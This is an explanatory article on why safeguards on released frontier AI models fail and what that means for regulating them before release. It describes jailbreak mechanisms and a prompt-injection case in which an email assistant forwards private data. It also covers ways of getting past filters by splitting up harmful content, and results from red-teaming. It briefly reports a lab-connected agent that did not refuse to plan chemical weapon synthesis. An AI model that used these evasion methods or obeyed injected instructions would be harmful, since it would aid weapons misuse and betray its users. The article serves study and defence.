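# The deployment-safety problem as a reason to regulate frontier AI models before release

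## The 2023 argument that safeguards on released models cannot be relied on

A frontier AI model is a highly capable, general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The deployment-safety problem is the difficulty of keeping such a model from causing harm once people outside the company that built it can use it. The name comes from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. The paper argued that governments should oversee these models from development onwards, rather than wait until someone misuses one. One of its three reasons was the weakness of safeguards on released models.

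### Models and safeguards in mid-2023

Frontier models are a subset of foundation models, which learn from very broad collections of text and computer code, usually by predicting the next word or fragment of a word. This simple training produces systems that can translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions on most subjects. Anderljung and colleagues counted a foundation model as "frontier" if it could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

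They chose the word "could" because a regulator has to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what those models can do. They suggested the amount of computation used in training as a rough stand-in, with 10²⁶ operations as an example threshold, and conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold for computation, so the boundary still moves. Its definition includes the agents and robots that developers build on top of the models.

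A developer can release a finished model in two broad ways. It can keep the model on servers it controls and let people use it through an app such as ChatGPT, or through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies build the model into their own products. Or it can publish the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. In *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence" Request for Information*, a submission to the White House from the Center for a New American Security, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) wrote that hosting a model lets the developer check customers' identities, monitor for misuse, withdraw access when a problem comes to light, and bar modifications that strip out the safeguards. The developer can do none of this once a model has been downloaded. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI likewise cited the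 ability to monitor for misuse and act on it as an advantage of releasing its best models through its own services and API.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, illustrates the safeguards of the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company first removed some unwanted material from the training data. Human trainers then wrote sample answers and ranked others from best to worst, and OpenAI trained the model towards the answers people preferred, including refusals of certain kinds of request. A separate copy of GPT-4 also graded answers against a written rubric, and OpenAI used these grades to reward the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. Outside the model, automated classifiers flagged content that might break OpenAI's usage policies, and human reviewers checked the classifiers' work. OpenAI warned, suspended or, in severe cases,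 banned users who kept asking for prohibited content.

These measures made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a standard test, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI still described its safeguards as limited and "brittle in some cases". It had trained the model on examples collected from people trying to get round its refusals, which reduced but did not fully solve the problem of jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It also warned that such measures would need to become extremely reliable as models became more capable and more risky. An 82% reduction may be acceptable for offensive text, but it would still leave a serious risk if users were asking for help with a pathogen.

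### Three claims about released models

Four months later the white paper used this kind of admission to argue for regulation. It has 24 authors, from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies. Three of the six lead authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and another contributor worked at Microsoft. The paper notes that those listed do not necessarily endorse every claim. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager summarised it in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a short piece for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the policy institute where Anderljung worked. They acknowledged that the presence of company staff "naturally raises concerns" about bias towards the companies' interests, called that suspicion healthy and asked readers to take little for granted.

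The suspicion applies more to some parts of the case than to others. A company gains little by admitting that its safeguards fail, so that part is fairly credible coming from company staff. A recommendation for licences is more suspect, because licences can protect the firms that already hold them, which the white paper itself lists among the dangers of regulation.

Anderljung and colleagues began their discussion of deployment safety by arguing that developers cannot fully specify what they want a model to do, or make sure that the model does it. They called reliable control of powerful models "a largely unsolved technical problem". Developers shape behaviour through examples and rewards, which never cover every situation. OpenAI had reported a small instance of this with GPT-4, which sometimes behaved in undesired ways where the instructions to its human trainers had been too vague. The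 argument covers accidents as well as misuse, because a model can misbehave without a malicious user.

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful instructions. "Frontier AI Regulation" granted that this can work well, but said hostile users had still found ways round it "in some cases". They used jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. In the paper's example, an email assistant reads an innocent-looking message and follows instructions buried in it to send the user's private data to the attacker. The paper noted that defences were improving, but called it unclear whether developers would ever be able to prevent misuse reliably in new situations. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Anderljung called this a cat-and-mouse game and said jailbreaks seemed to be getting more complicated and harder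 to pull off.

As evidence that jailbreaks worked, the authors cited a public archive of model failures, a website that collected jailbreaks and a news article. They gave no success rate. These sources showed that refusals could fail, but not how often they failed, how much skill an attacker needed, or whether a jailbroken model would give genuinely dangerous help.

The last of the three claims is that harm often depends on context the developer cannot see. A model that can write a company's internal announcements can also write disinformation for a propagandist. Editing a photograph of someone can be art if the person has agreed to it and harassment if not. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that a colleague studying phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people, had got GPT-4 to draft a phishing message aimed at a particular politician. The model complied because research on such attacks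 is a legitimate use, and nothing in the conversation could prove who was asking.

Better refusal training does not solve this problem, because the information the model needs is not in the conversation. Without it, the model can only refuse both the researcher and the fraudster or help both. The white paper noted that nearly every attempt to block bad uses also hinders good ones. One option is to find out who the user is. In a later article with the same main title, *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) suggested that developers might have to restrict systems able to identify new pathogens to vetted researchers.

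The three paragraphs discuss only safeguards trained into the model itself, a narrower subject than their conclusion suggests. They do not examine filters outside the model, or monitoring, account bans and identity checks, some of which are recommended elsewhere in the paper. The wider claim, that developers' measures may not always be foolproof and that malicious users may keep adapting their attacks, appears only in one sentence of the introduction to the three problems.

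### How the two companion problems make it worse

The paper's other two reasons for regulation add to the difficulty. One is the unexpected capabilities problem: a model can develop abilities its developer did not expect. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computation and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had appeared suddenly as models grew. Some researchers attribute the jumps to how testers score answers. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing scoring is often the kind that matters, as when the question is whether a self-driving car crashes.

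Other abilities come to light only after release. Asking a model to reason step by step improves its answers on many tasks, but Anderljung and Korinek pointed out that this was discovered nine months after GPT-3 became widely available to researchers. Users can also add abilities by connecting models to tools such as search engines and calculators, or by training them further on specialised material. Developers can teach a model to refuse the dangerous requests they have thought of, but they can't anticipate requests that depend on abilities nobody has noticed yet.

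The proliferation problem is that models, and the knowledge of how to build them, spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could make one. A developer may publish a model, thieves may steal it, or a rival may reproduce its abilities. Reproduction commonly took a year or two, but models can spread faster through leaks. When Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights (the parameters) of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users had posted them on several websites within a week. Monitoring and account bans depend on the developer's servers, so they don't work on copies run elsewhere.

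Anderljung combined the three problems into a sequence of events for 80,000 Hours. A developer trains a model, adds safeguards and releases it. Later, someone discovers a dangerous ability the developer missed. By then, copies have spread widely and nobody can recall them. He concluded that regulation might have to start before anyone uses a model to do something harmful.

### From weak safeguards to a gate

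A pre-release gate forbids a release until the model passes a test or someone gives permission. Post-release enforcement lets the developer release the model first and relies on later fines, bans, compulsory fixes, recalls or lawsuits. Anderljung and colleagues discussed both approaches. A supervisory authority could penalise developers after the fact for ignoring safety standards. Their "more anticipatory, preventative" alternative was to require a government licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one.

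Lawyers call the licensing version approval regulation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defines it as a system of government licences and certificates that permit a product to be developed, produced and marketed, and cites the US regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power as models. The idea already had supporters in 2023, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts his Senate testimony in favour of licensing.

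The distinction between a gate and enforcement can be unclear. For example, a law might require developers to test their own models and withhold those that fail, with penalties for developers that disobey. The developers would then operate the gate themselves. The white paper's four-level protocol, which bases how freely a developer may release a model on its assessed risk, could work this way or under a licence.

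Weak safeguards do not justify a gate on their own. Someone who accepts that refusals leak could just as well conclude that developers should build better filters, or that courts should make them pay for the damage. The authors never set out their case for a gate as a list, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. Safeguards on released models fail against determined users.
2. When safeguards fail, the harm could be severe.
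3. Action after the harm comes too late.
4. A test before release can tell dangerous releases from acceptable ones.
5. The gate costs less than the harm it prevents.

The passage on deployment safety is an argument for premise 1, within the limits described above. How much failure is acceptable depends on premise 2. A developer can tolerate many jailbreaks that produce rude jokes, but even one that produces a usable weapon design may be unacceptable.

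Anderljung and colleagues supported premise 2 partly with early signs and partly by assumption. They cited an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Their definition of frontier AI, however, excludes narrow systems like that one. A closer example was an agent built on a language model and connected to an automated laboratory, which did not always refuse to plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. They wrote that existing foundation models did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, but they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called the probability "ambiguous" but high enough to warrant targeted regulation.

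The argument also includes a condition that makes premise 2 harder to satisfy. A capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model makes the risk significantly higher than it would be without the model. If instructions for making a weapon are easy to find elsewhere, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

Premise 3 holds largely by definition. In an appendix, *Frontier AI Regulation* limits its proposal to the development of models that could cause harms so serious that "ex post remedies will be insufficient", meaning remedies after the event. This defines which models the proposal covers but does not show that any actual model is among them. The proliferation problem gives the premise real support where a model's weights are public or stolen, since no regulator can recall them. The support is weaker for a hosted model, because time may pass between its release and the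 first serious harm, and a developer that notices trouble in that time can still restrict or withdraw the model. The paper relies on this possibility when it asks developers to keep the ability to roll back a released model at short notice.

Premise 4 is the hardest to defend, partly because of the 2023 paper's own argument. The paper described methods for testing dangerous capabilities as at an early stage, and called for future tests to be more standardised, less reliant on the tester's judgement and better indicators of real danger. It also said that testing a foundation model for everything it might do well is nearly impossible. In support, it quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had said that a developer must deploy a model "to a million people" before discovering some of its abilities. OpenAI had also conceded that there is a limit to what it can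 learn in a lab. If abilities often stay hidden until after release, a test before release will miss some of them, so the unexpected capabilities problem is as much a reason to doubt the results of careful testing as a reason to do it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* recommended a risk assessment before release and monitoring afterwards. Developers would repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months, take reports of incidents, and tighten the safeguards whenever the assessed risk went up. The paper listed how well anyone can anticipate the risks among the main uncertainties of this approach.

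They offered a tentative judgement on premise 5, but no estimate. Regulation could slow useful innovation, burden safety research, concentrate power in the licensed companies, or give governments a tool to abuse. Developers might also move to countries with looser rules. But they expected the burden to fall on very few firms, because frontier models are so expensive to train. That is an assumption, and they said that if it failed and millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to regulate how people use the models and to defend against dangerous uses.

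Given these doubts, "Frontier AI Regulation" supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It warned that licensing the AI systems of 2023 could impose an excessive burden. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that he favoured licences both for companies that develop frontier models and for each release, but was less sure about licences for training runs. Some of his co-authors were less certain about this kind of regime. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager listed as an open question whether licensing was warranted or feasible at the time.

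Six months later Anderljung and Korinek were firmer. They wrote that developers of the riskiest systems might have to make a "safety case", a reasoned argument backed by evidence that the model does not pose unacceptable risks, which the regulator would probe. They rejected letting a regulator block only those models it had proved unsafe, because the stakes are high and the companies know far more about the technology than the regulator does. They also wrote that the case for acting early would weaken if AI systems turned out less risky than expected or if progress slowed. In the first case governments could lighten the rules, and in the second they could wait to respond until more harms had occurred.

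## Refusal training and filters, and how well they resist jailbreaks

The case for regulating frontier models before release starts from the premise that safeguards on released models fail against determined users. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues supported this premise with examples but no success rates. Researchers have since measured how often the two main technical safeguards fail and how much work an attacker must do to defeat them. These safeguards are refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, and filters, or classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful.

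### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost any opening, including a question about making poison. Developers change this in stages, using sample answers and human rankings like those OpenAI collected for GPT-4. The developer first trains the model to imitate the sample answers, some of which are refusals, and then trains another system, the reward model, to predict the rankings. After that, the language model answers many requests, the reward model scores each answer, and the training software adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call this stage reinforcement learning from human feedback.

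Refusal training makes refusal the most likely response to requests that resemble those in the training set. It does not give the model a list of banned subjects, so the developer has to test how far refusal extends to unfamiliar requests.

OpenAI found that this procedure left GPT-4 too compliant with some harmful requests and too cautious with some harmless ones. An early version would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. To address both problems, OpenAI used the second copy of GPT-4 to grade answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the grader sorted them into four classes: refusals in the style OpenAI wanted, evasive or rambling refusals, answers with forbidden content, and harmless answers. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, also attacked the model before release, and OpenAI turned some of their findings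 into further training data.

Besides the 82% drop in responses to forbidden requests, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often than GPT-3.5. Both figures are averages over a set of test requests, so they do not measure how often someone trying to get past the refusals would succeed. OpenAI wrote that because jailbreaks still existed, developers also needed to monitor for abuse and be able to improve a model quickly.

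### Why refusals give way

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which appeared in the same month as the white paper, traced these failures to two features of the training.

One reason jailbreaks work is that a model's training aims can conflict, which Wei and colleagues called "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but a jailbreak can set them against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or producing a very improbable continuation. The model answers if its training in the first two aims outweighs its safety training.

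The other is a gap in coverage, which they called "mismatched generalization". General training takes in far more text, in far more forms, than safety training does. A model can therefore understand some kinds of request that its safety training didn't cover, and answer them competently without refusing.

To test the explanation, the researchers designed attacks around each weakness and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using only ordinary chat access. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming, in which people try to make a model or its safeguards fail, and another 317 that they did not look at until they had finished collecting data. The attacks succeeded on all 32 and on over 96% of the requests overall. When the researchers changed only the wording that created the conflict between aims, the attack stopped working, which is good evidence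 that they had found the cause.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model gave an answer on the subject, whether or not the answer was correct. They remarked that jailbroken answers often looked accurate, but they did not measure this. The experiment shows that refusals failed almost completely in 2023, but not how much dangerous help an attacker would have got.

Other researchers found weaknesses at the same time. Kang and colleagues got past GPT-3.5's defences with ideas from conventional computer security. Li and colleagues extracted personal information from safety-trained models. Zou and colleagues showed that a computer could search for jailbreaks automatically and that a single jailbreak could work on many requests.

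Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem. More data and computation do not remove a conflict between aims, and they may widen the gap in what safety training covers, since a more capable model understands more kinds of input. The researchers argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise an attacker can exploit an ability that the model has and the safeguard lacks.

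### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even a safeguard that fails rarely may fail often enough for a patient attacker. Suppose that one attempt gets through with probability *p*, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

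1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts lets 0.1% through. Someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and after 3,000 tries the chance is 95%. If the developer cuts the failure rate to 0.01%, the chance in 1,000 tries drops to just under 10%, but in 10,000 tries it is again about 63%.

Attackers can automate jailbreak attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. After a model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the testers sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave a recipe.

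Real attempts are rarely independent, which can greatly change the overall chance of success. If one attack in every thousand always works and the rest never do, someone who picks one at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success, while someone who picks again at random before each of 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance. Skilled attackers do better than that because they build on attempts that came close, which raises their chance of success per attempt. Once somebody publishes a successful attack, it works almost every time for anyone who copies it, until the developer finds a fix.

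Developers can also reduce *n*. If *p* is 0.1% and a company bans an account after ten failed attempts, an attacker has about a 1% chance of success per account and needs about 100 accounts to get back to 63%. How well bans work therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account.

The same reasoning applies to layers of defence. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks will together miss only 0.25% if their errors are independent, but still 5% if they miss the same attacks.

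### Filters and what they block by mistake

A filter can check a request before it reaches the model, or check the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway. Either way, the filter produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which it blocks. A lower threshold blocks more harmful exchanges but also more legitimate ones.

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly stops innocent people. Suppose one request in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon, and a filter blocks 50 in 100,000 (0.05%). At most one of those 50 came from someone dangerous. The other 49 probably came from people such as chemists, biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work most resembles the requests it is meant to block. Even when the average refusal rate is low, the rate for these people can be much higher.

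A developer could achieve perfect safety by blocking every request, so useful tests count refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar questions that are unsafe. Scale Labs uses a dataset called FORTRESS to rank models by their tendency to produce harmful content, and also reports how often each model refuses harmless requests.

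Anthropic has published detailed tests of its filters, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. The filters are based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes large numbers of sample requests and answers in each category. Software then translates them, rephrases them and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains one filter on the requests and another on the answers. After every word or fragment of a word, the answer filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the model off if the estimate passes a threshold. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and retrain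 the filters.

Sharma and colleagues set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful tasks rather than a single answer. They reasoned that an occasional leak would not be enough for a non-expert trying to make a weapon, who would need correct, detailed answers to many questions in a row and could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. He has a point when the attacker already knows most of the process and is missing one step. Focusing on universal jailbreaks makes sense for the novice Anthropic had in mind, but the results are weak evidence of how well the defenses would stop an expert.

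### How Anthropic's filters stood up to testing

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account on Anthropic's website, 183 actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unguarded model, the best attacker got answers to six.

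The prototype was impractical to sell, however, because it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic built a version with an acceptable refusal rate, but tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts rather than the thousands of hours of human attack that the prototype had faced. The filters cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and raised running costs by 23.7%.

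A public challenge in February 2025 made up for part of this. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could watch for people who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weaknesses it found. These points are fair for a novice, but they apply less to someone with enough training to judge the answers.

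In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in this version and found that attackers could get past the filters by breaking up or disguising harmful material, so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. In the next version, they replaced the separate checks with an "exchange" filter that reads the answer together with the request. This took more computation, so they added a lighter first stage that examines all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange filter.

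In the final version, the first stage is a "probe", a simple calculation on the signals inside the model as it writes. It needs almost no extra computation because the model has already produced those signals. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which takes a weighted average of the probe's score and the score of a separate filter. The two work well together because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary filters, and layered defences depend on this. A probe also partly provides the parity that Wei and colleagues asked for, because it uses the guarded model's own processing of the text.

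Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their results for four designs follow.

| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
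| 2025 design, retuned | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find. One success in 198,000 attempts gives a *p* of about 0.0005%. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% against a safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts.

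That comparison needs some caution because one success is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the final version were no better than the 2025 design, testers would have expected three or four successes in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The company also tested the designs on different Claude models. The running cost certainly fell, and the final version is probably more robust than the retuned 2025 design.

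The bounty results also make the filters look slightly stronger than they are. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme did so, with much effort and automated tools.

A jailbreak that gets past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a hard science test, but its score fell to 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks that had beaten the older filters. The drop varied so much between the two attacks, though, that Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find others that weaken the model less.

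### How much work it takes to break current models

Anthropic designed, ran and scored those tests itself. The UK AI Security Institute attacks models from many companies, using professional red-teamers who adapt their methods as they go. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models without safeguards, so the loss of quality that Anthropic measured may be small for the best attackers.

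The UK AI Security Institute compared how hard it was to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The institute expected that a novice would need far longer.

This progress was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, contrasted the five hours needed to jailbreak a model for biological misuse with the ten minutes needed for other harmful content. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models from other developers. The institute attributed these differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences and where it chooses to use them. Biology may also be easier to guard than other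 subjects, because some of the most dangerous requests have few innocent uses.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Using results from a public attack competition, the institute found that scores on a standard science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This fits the 2023 prediction by Wei and colleagues that scaling alone would not solve the problem.

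By 2026 there were signs of strong defences outside biology too. The Star reported in May that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Davies had reported ten minutes for harmful content outside biology, but the models and requests differed, so the two times are only roughly comparable.

Two months later, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, compared companies' models directly. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same attacks on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. They gathered 67 techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. Attacks that worked on small samples were then tried on the full set of 360 harmful requests,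 which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these fields.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
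| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Someone drawing random attacks from this collection would have a better than even chance of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 within 11 draws. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked on the model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the results, put the cost of finding a jailbreak for cyber requests alone at $24. These sums cover only the search and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They are useful for comparing models, but they are not prices at which anyone could buy a jailbreak.

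The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. Timm and colleagues compared their automated scoring with human judgements of 600 attempts. The automated scoring missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. The human judges checked that answers were specific and usable, but they were not weapons experts, so the study does not show that the instructions would have worked.

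The two zeros are harder to interpret. A model that yields to 0.3% of such attacks would still resist 1,000 random ones about 5% of the time. More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, because these cost too much to run at such a scale, and they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The US government also forced Claude Fable 5 offline in 2026 over a jailbreak. Still, the zeros show that these two models resist a large range of publicly known techniques, which broke the other two for less than the price of a cheap phone.

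FAR.AI turned that result into a "Minimal Standard". To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, current safeguards that stop all known or easily discovered versions of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Other companies already use all the necessary defences in their products and have described them publicly, so a developer whose model falls short could have fixed its weaknesses. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure.

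A new version of a model can resist jailbreaks better in some fields and worse in others. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many weaknesses as the old one in the other four fields. A later version, Grok 4.7, ranks third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security company's ranking. F5 uses a different test, so its ranking does not show whether the weaknesses FAR.AI found remain.

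The public evidence is also incomplete. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that confidentiality agreements keep some researchers from publishing the jailbreaks they find, and that companies have reasons to play down how severe the reported ones are. Unpublished failures would make defences look stronger than they are. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, so he knows the system first-hand but also has an interest in more outside testing. Even so, he has become more hopeful. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the leaderboard, introduces him as someone who until recently doubted that effective defences were possible.

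### What is left of the 2023 premise

The premise still holds if it means that someone can get past the safeguards on a released model. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards on every system it tested, and FAR.AI's results for the two strongest models in 2026 do not cover the kind of attack most likely to succeed against them.

But that reading of the premise covers both a safeguard that fails in ten minutes to a trick from a forum and one that takes a professional a full working day to break. The difference matters for stopping novices who want to make a biological or chemical weapon, because they have the most to gain from a capable model and are the least able to invent a new jailbreak. Against them, raising the expert work required from minutes to hours matters more than whether a specialist can still break the model. But seven hours of work, or $14,000,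 would hardly slow a well-funded group with its own experts.

The difficulty of finding a jailbreak protects people only while the jailbreak stays private. If an expert spends 30 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then posts it online, every novice who reads the post can use it. Protection then depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness. Developers can do this for hosted models but not for models with open weights, so the 2023 premise applies to open-weight models almost unchanged.

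An attacker can also try Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro after Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol refuses to help. If those models can give the same help, the stronger safeguards have cost the attacker a few hundred dollars at most. The UK AI Security Institute values strong defences mainly for the delay they provide. If the most capable models are also the best defended, governments and companies have time to prepare before cheaper, less protected models catch up. According to FAR.AI's figures, two of the four leading developers were not providing that delay in July 2026.

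Whether the premise holds therefore now depends on the model and the subject. The 2023 paper treated the weakness of safeguards as a largely unsolved technical problem, and against the most skilled attackers it remains one. But much of the weakness that testers found in 2025 and 2026 arose because developers had not installed defences that their competitors were already using.

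## Usage policies, monitoring and account bans

Refusal training and filters work on each exchange as it happens. A developer that hosts its own model can also review weeks of traffic, work out what a customer is doing, close the account and warn the intended victims. The 2023 white paper left open how well this works, but developers have since published enough cases for a partial answer.

### From a forbidden use to a closed account

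A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic's policy prohibits weapons design, among other things, and a companion policy excludes countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The policies do not prevent misuse by themselves, but they let the company close an account without showing that its owner broke a law. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy and signing up from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban.

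The developer stores requests and answers and runs classifiers over them to find violations. Anthropic has also studied traffic in bulk with Clio, which groups conversations by subject, and with hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual exchanges and then summarises the summaries. Human investigators handle the worst cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, they review what the user was doing, identify who is responsible if the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve detection. Anthropic also passes some cases to the authorities, to victims and to other AI companies.

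Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page reports 11.4 million account bans in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* quotes company figures of 1.45 million bans and 52,000 appeals for the previous six months, with 1,700 of the appeals succeeding. The almost eightfold rise in bans could be due to more misuse, better detection or more people opening accounts in bulk. Someone who loses ten accounts is counted ten times, so the totals don't show how many people the bans kept out.

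### Traffic the developer does not keep

Investigators can review only stored traffic. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer does not keep their requests or the model's answers. When Anthropic launched its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5, it required these customers to accept 30 days of storage, citing the models' much greater capabilities. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the company promised to log every time an employee looked at the data, use it only for safety and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

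Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after the launch because customers objected, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. By then, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a way of monitoring for misuse without keeping the customer's text. Anthropic is preparing a system that lets eligible organisations hold the records in storage they control. Either system might preserve most of the benefit of logging, but the reversal shows how quickly paying customers can undo a safeguard that applies to everyone.

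### Why most alarms are false

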